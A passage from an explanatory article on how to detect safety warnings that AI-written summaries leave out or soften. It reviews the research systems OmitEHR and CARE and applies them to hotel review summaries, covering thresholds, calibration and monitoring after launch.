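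Softened warnings may be harder to catch than missing ones. The single prompt caught 53 per cent of the omissions when the fact was completely missing, 28 per cent when a fragment remained and 7 per cent when the note restated the fact elsewhere. "A few guests had issues with the food" resembles a fragment of the reports that guests went to hospital. A checker for hotel summaries should check separately whether the summary mentions the illness, whether it says that guests went to hospital and whether it gives the right number.

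The list for a hotel also has to be much shorter, with only grade A reports on it. When the researchers extended the rule to supporting facts, it caught 59 per cent of the omissions but also flagged 36 per cent of the complete notes, because a good note leaves out many minor details. A 60-word summary of 1,000 reviews leaves out far more, so a checker that listed everything would flag every hotel.

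The checker should also find those reports itself. If it reuses the summarizer's list of claims, any report the summarizer's classifier missed will be missing from both the list and the summary, so the check will pass. Using a different model or searching the original reviews more broadly makes the checker and summarizer less likely to miss the same report. A separate faithfulness check is still necessary because the stepwise method was poor at detecting added or altered content.

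### Learning what to include from past summaries

*OmitEHR* chooses the list of facts to check by learning from summaries that clinicians wrote in the past. The researchers collected notes from 5,000 hospital admissions, 2.9 million sentences in total, along with the clinician's summary for each patient. GPT-5-mini labeled each sentence by whether the clinician's summary reflected its content, and a smaller model learned to predict the label. For a new patient, the system ranks all the sentences in the notes by this prediction, asks a language model whether the new summary covers each of the top 100, and reports any that are missing.

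Two clinicians reviewed the results for 25 admissions without knowing which system had produced them. For each admission, they judged ten suspected omissions from OmitEHR and ten from a system in which GPT-5-mini rated the importance of every sentence:

| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini rates importance |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 of 250 (56%) | 83 of 250 (33%) |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 71 of 250 (28%) | 17 of 250 (7%) |
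| Admissions with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR was also cheaper, at 3 to 13 cents per summary. The clinicians disagreed about many of the suspected omissions, though, and the researchers didn't mix in any false ones to see how readily the clinicians would confirm them. The study doesn't show how many omissions the system missed. Finding out would have required the clinicians to read entire records, which averaged about 580 sentences.

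As noted earlier, a system trained on a hotel site's old summaries could learn to leave out food poisoning. Rarity alone doesn't cause this, because the model predicts how likely a writer is to include a sentence that is already in the source. Suppose 40 of 100,000 review sentences in the training data report a hospital stay. The model can learn to rank such sentences near the top if the earlier writers included all 40, but it will learn to rank them near the bottom if they included none. In that case, the checker won't flag a hospital stay that the summarizer leaves out.

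Clinicians don't seem to choose content by how often it is repeated. In the OmitEHR data, how often a sentence recurred in a patient's notes barely helped predict whether the clinician's summary would reflect it, though this counted repeated sentences, not repeated topics. At a hotel site, the past summaries may come from a system that ranks themes by frequency, and a model trained on them would learn to do the same. OmitEHR also learned from summaries written before language models were widely used, and most hotel sites probably have no such archive.

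Even with good examples, a rare type of warning has little influence on a model's training, and overall accuracy would hide its mistakes on those warnings. The developer should measure separately how well the model ranks severe reports, and send every grade A report to the coverage check regardless of its rank. Safety experts' grades would be better training labels than old summaries. None of this has been tested directly yet, since the OmitEHR study didn't separate rare dangers from other omissions.

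### How CARE sets its thresholds

A checker that scores sentences needs a threshold for deciding which ones to show a person. If the threshold is too strict, it hides real omissions, and if it is too loose, the person has to reread the whole source. *CARE* describes a way to choose thresholds for medical text with a statistical guarantee.

The method starts with a set of calibration documents. For each one, GPT-5 labels which source sentences a good summary should include and which of those the actual summary covers. An important sentence that the summary doesn't cover counts as a true omission.

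A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, then scores every sentence. It rates each sentence's importance five times as essential (1), relevant (0.5) or not relevant (0), and the software averages the ratings. It also rates coverage five times as covered (1), partial (0.5) or omitted (0), and the software subtracts that average from 1 to get non-coverage. Suppose the model rates the guest's sentence about her son's two nights on a drip as essential four times and relevant once. Its importance is 0.9. If the summary reads "a few guests had issues with the food" and the model rates coverage as partial twice and omitted three times, non-coverage is 0.8. The software shows the reviewer each sentence whose importance is at least τ and whose non-coverage is at least γ.

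The software chooses τ and γ from 441 pairs of values. A pair's loss on a document is the share of true omissions it would fail to show, or zero if the document has none. The software tests the pairs in a fixed order, starting with the loosest, and stops at the first one that fails. A pair passes if the calibration data rule out an average loss above 15 per cent. The software then picks the passing pair that shows the fewest sentences. If future documents resemble the calibration documents, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the chosen pair has a true average loss of 15 per cent or less.

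The software has to test the two thresholds together. When the researchers set τ alone and then added a coverage threshold, the second threshold hid some of the omissions that the first had let through. The average loss rose to between 19 and 50 per cent on the five collections they tested. When they set both thresholds together, it was between 2 and 10 per cent.

The guarantee can require a lot of reading. Reviewers would see 26 per cent of the source sentences for chest X-ray reports and 29 per cent for conversations between doctors and patients. For the three collections with longer documents and shorter summaries, they would see 62 to 72 per cent, which in one collection meant 236 of about 359 sentences per patient. A hotel summary compresses its sources far more than any of these, so the share could be higher still, although a good importance score would let reviewers skip most sentences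 about the beach.

The guarantee also depends on what GPT-5 labels as an omission. When two clinicians labeled 15 of the conversations, the average loss was 7 per cent by one clinician's labels and 21 per cent, above the limit, by the other's. On hospital records, the average loss was about 10 per cent for both.

The clinician study mentioned earlier had only three readers, and the increase in the share of omissions they found themselves could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). In an automatic check of the edited summaries, omissions fell by similar amounts with and without the software, so it isn't clear that the flags improved the summaries.

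### A guarantee for severe warnings

A checker can keep its average loss below 15 per cent and still miss every report of a hospital stay. Suppose each hotel summary in a collection leaves out 20 important points, one of which is a hospital stay. A checker that shows the other 19 every time has an average loss of 5 per cent. Summaries without omissions lower the average further.

In the medical tests, the guarantee held for the three collections with long documents, but the software missed at least one true omission in 56 to 94 per cent of those documents. The researchers say their method could also weight losses by severity, but they didn't try this because they had no clinically validated weights.

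For hotels, a developer could calibrate on grade A warnings alone. The calibration set would contain only hotels whose summaries left out a grade A warning, because the others would lower the average loss. The loss would be 1 if the checker failed to show any such warning and 0 otherwise. A severity score would replace the importance score, and both thresholds would still need to be calibrated together.

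The difficulty is finding enough examples. The calculation is the same as for planted warnings: if the checker misses none in *n* calibration hotels, (1 − α)ⁿ must be 0.05 or less, where α is the highest acceptable miss rate. Suppose 5 per cent of hotels have a grade A warning and the summarizer omits it in one case out of five, so that 1 hotel in 100 is suitable for calibration:

| Highest acceptable miss rate | Calibration hotels needed, with no misses | Hotels to search |
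|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19 | 1,900 |
| 5% | 59 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 |

A single miss raises the number of hotels in the second row from 59 to 93. People would also have to search the reviews carefully, because a warning that nobody found can't count as a miss. Planted warnings can make up for a shortage of known real ones, but the guarantee then applies only to warnings like the planted ones.

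When CARE has too few examples, it shows the reviewer the entire source, which would be useless for 1,000 reviews. A hotel site could instead have a person compare every suspected grade A report with the summary. For the invented hotel, the classifier in the earlier example would flag about 15 reports, so the comparison wouldn't take long.

### Monitoring after launch

Thresholds that work in a test can fail on live text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* also reports a trial on 261 notes from three commercial products. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of them. With the original thresholds, the stepwise method's false-alarm rate rose from 2.7 to 22.4 per cent, and the single prompt's rose from 6.2 to 44.2 per cent. Some of these alarms may have been real omissions that the panel had missed. After the researchers reset its threshold using the real notes, the single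 prompt caught 32.2 per cent of the omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2 per cent. A hotel site should set its thresholds on real summaries and check them again whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

Monitoring must also catch the warnings that the checker misses, which requires evidence from outside the checker. No study here tests such monitoring for review summaries, so the methods below are proposals.

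A person can audit a sample of pages. Suppose a site has 10,000 hotels, 500 of them have a grade A warning, and the summaries omit that warning for 100 of the 500. A random sample of 300 pages would contain about three of these omissions. If the site already knows which 500 hotels have a warning, 300 pages from that group would contain about 60, which is enough to show whether a new version of the summarizer omits fewer. But this sample leaves out hotels whose warnings the classifier never found, so the site needs to check some random pages as well.

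Auditing a random page properly can take hours. If a hotel has 1,000 reviews of 100 words each, reading them all at 250 words per minute takes more than six and a half hours. To save time, the site can run several different searches and have the auditor read only the reviews that at least one search finds, and read every review for only a few hotels. Auditors should write down the severe reports before they look at the summary, because a smooth summary may influence what they consider important.

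A company can also check its old summaries against recalls and confirmed outbreaks. When a health authority confirms an outbreak at a hotel, a review site can look up the summary it was showing the week before and search the reviews from that time. If guests had already reported the illness and the summary didn't mention it, the site has found a real omission without relying on its own classifier. If no guest had reported it, there was no warning for the summary to include. A shop can do the same for each product recall, since some reviews describe a defect before the recall. This works only if the company keeps dated copies of its summaries and of the output of each step. It will also find few missing warnings about harassment or assault, which rarely lead to a public notice.

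Finally, users can report omissions. A button labeled "This summary leaves out a safety problem" would be more useful than one labeled "not helpful", which doesn't identify the problem. The best person to ask is a guest who wrote a severe review, because she knows one thing the summary should contain. The site can send her the next summary and ask whether it describes what happened to her family. Competitors could misuse the button and many guests won't reply, so the number of complaints is a poor estimate of how often warnings disappear. But the site can still use each complaint to look for a specific review in the saved output.
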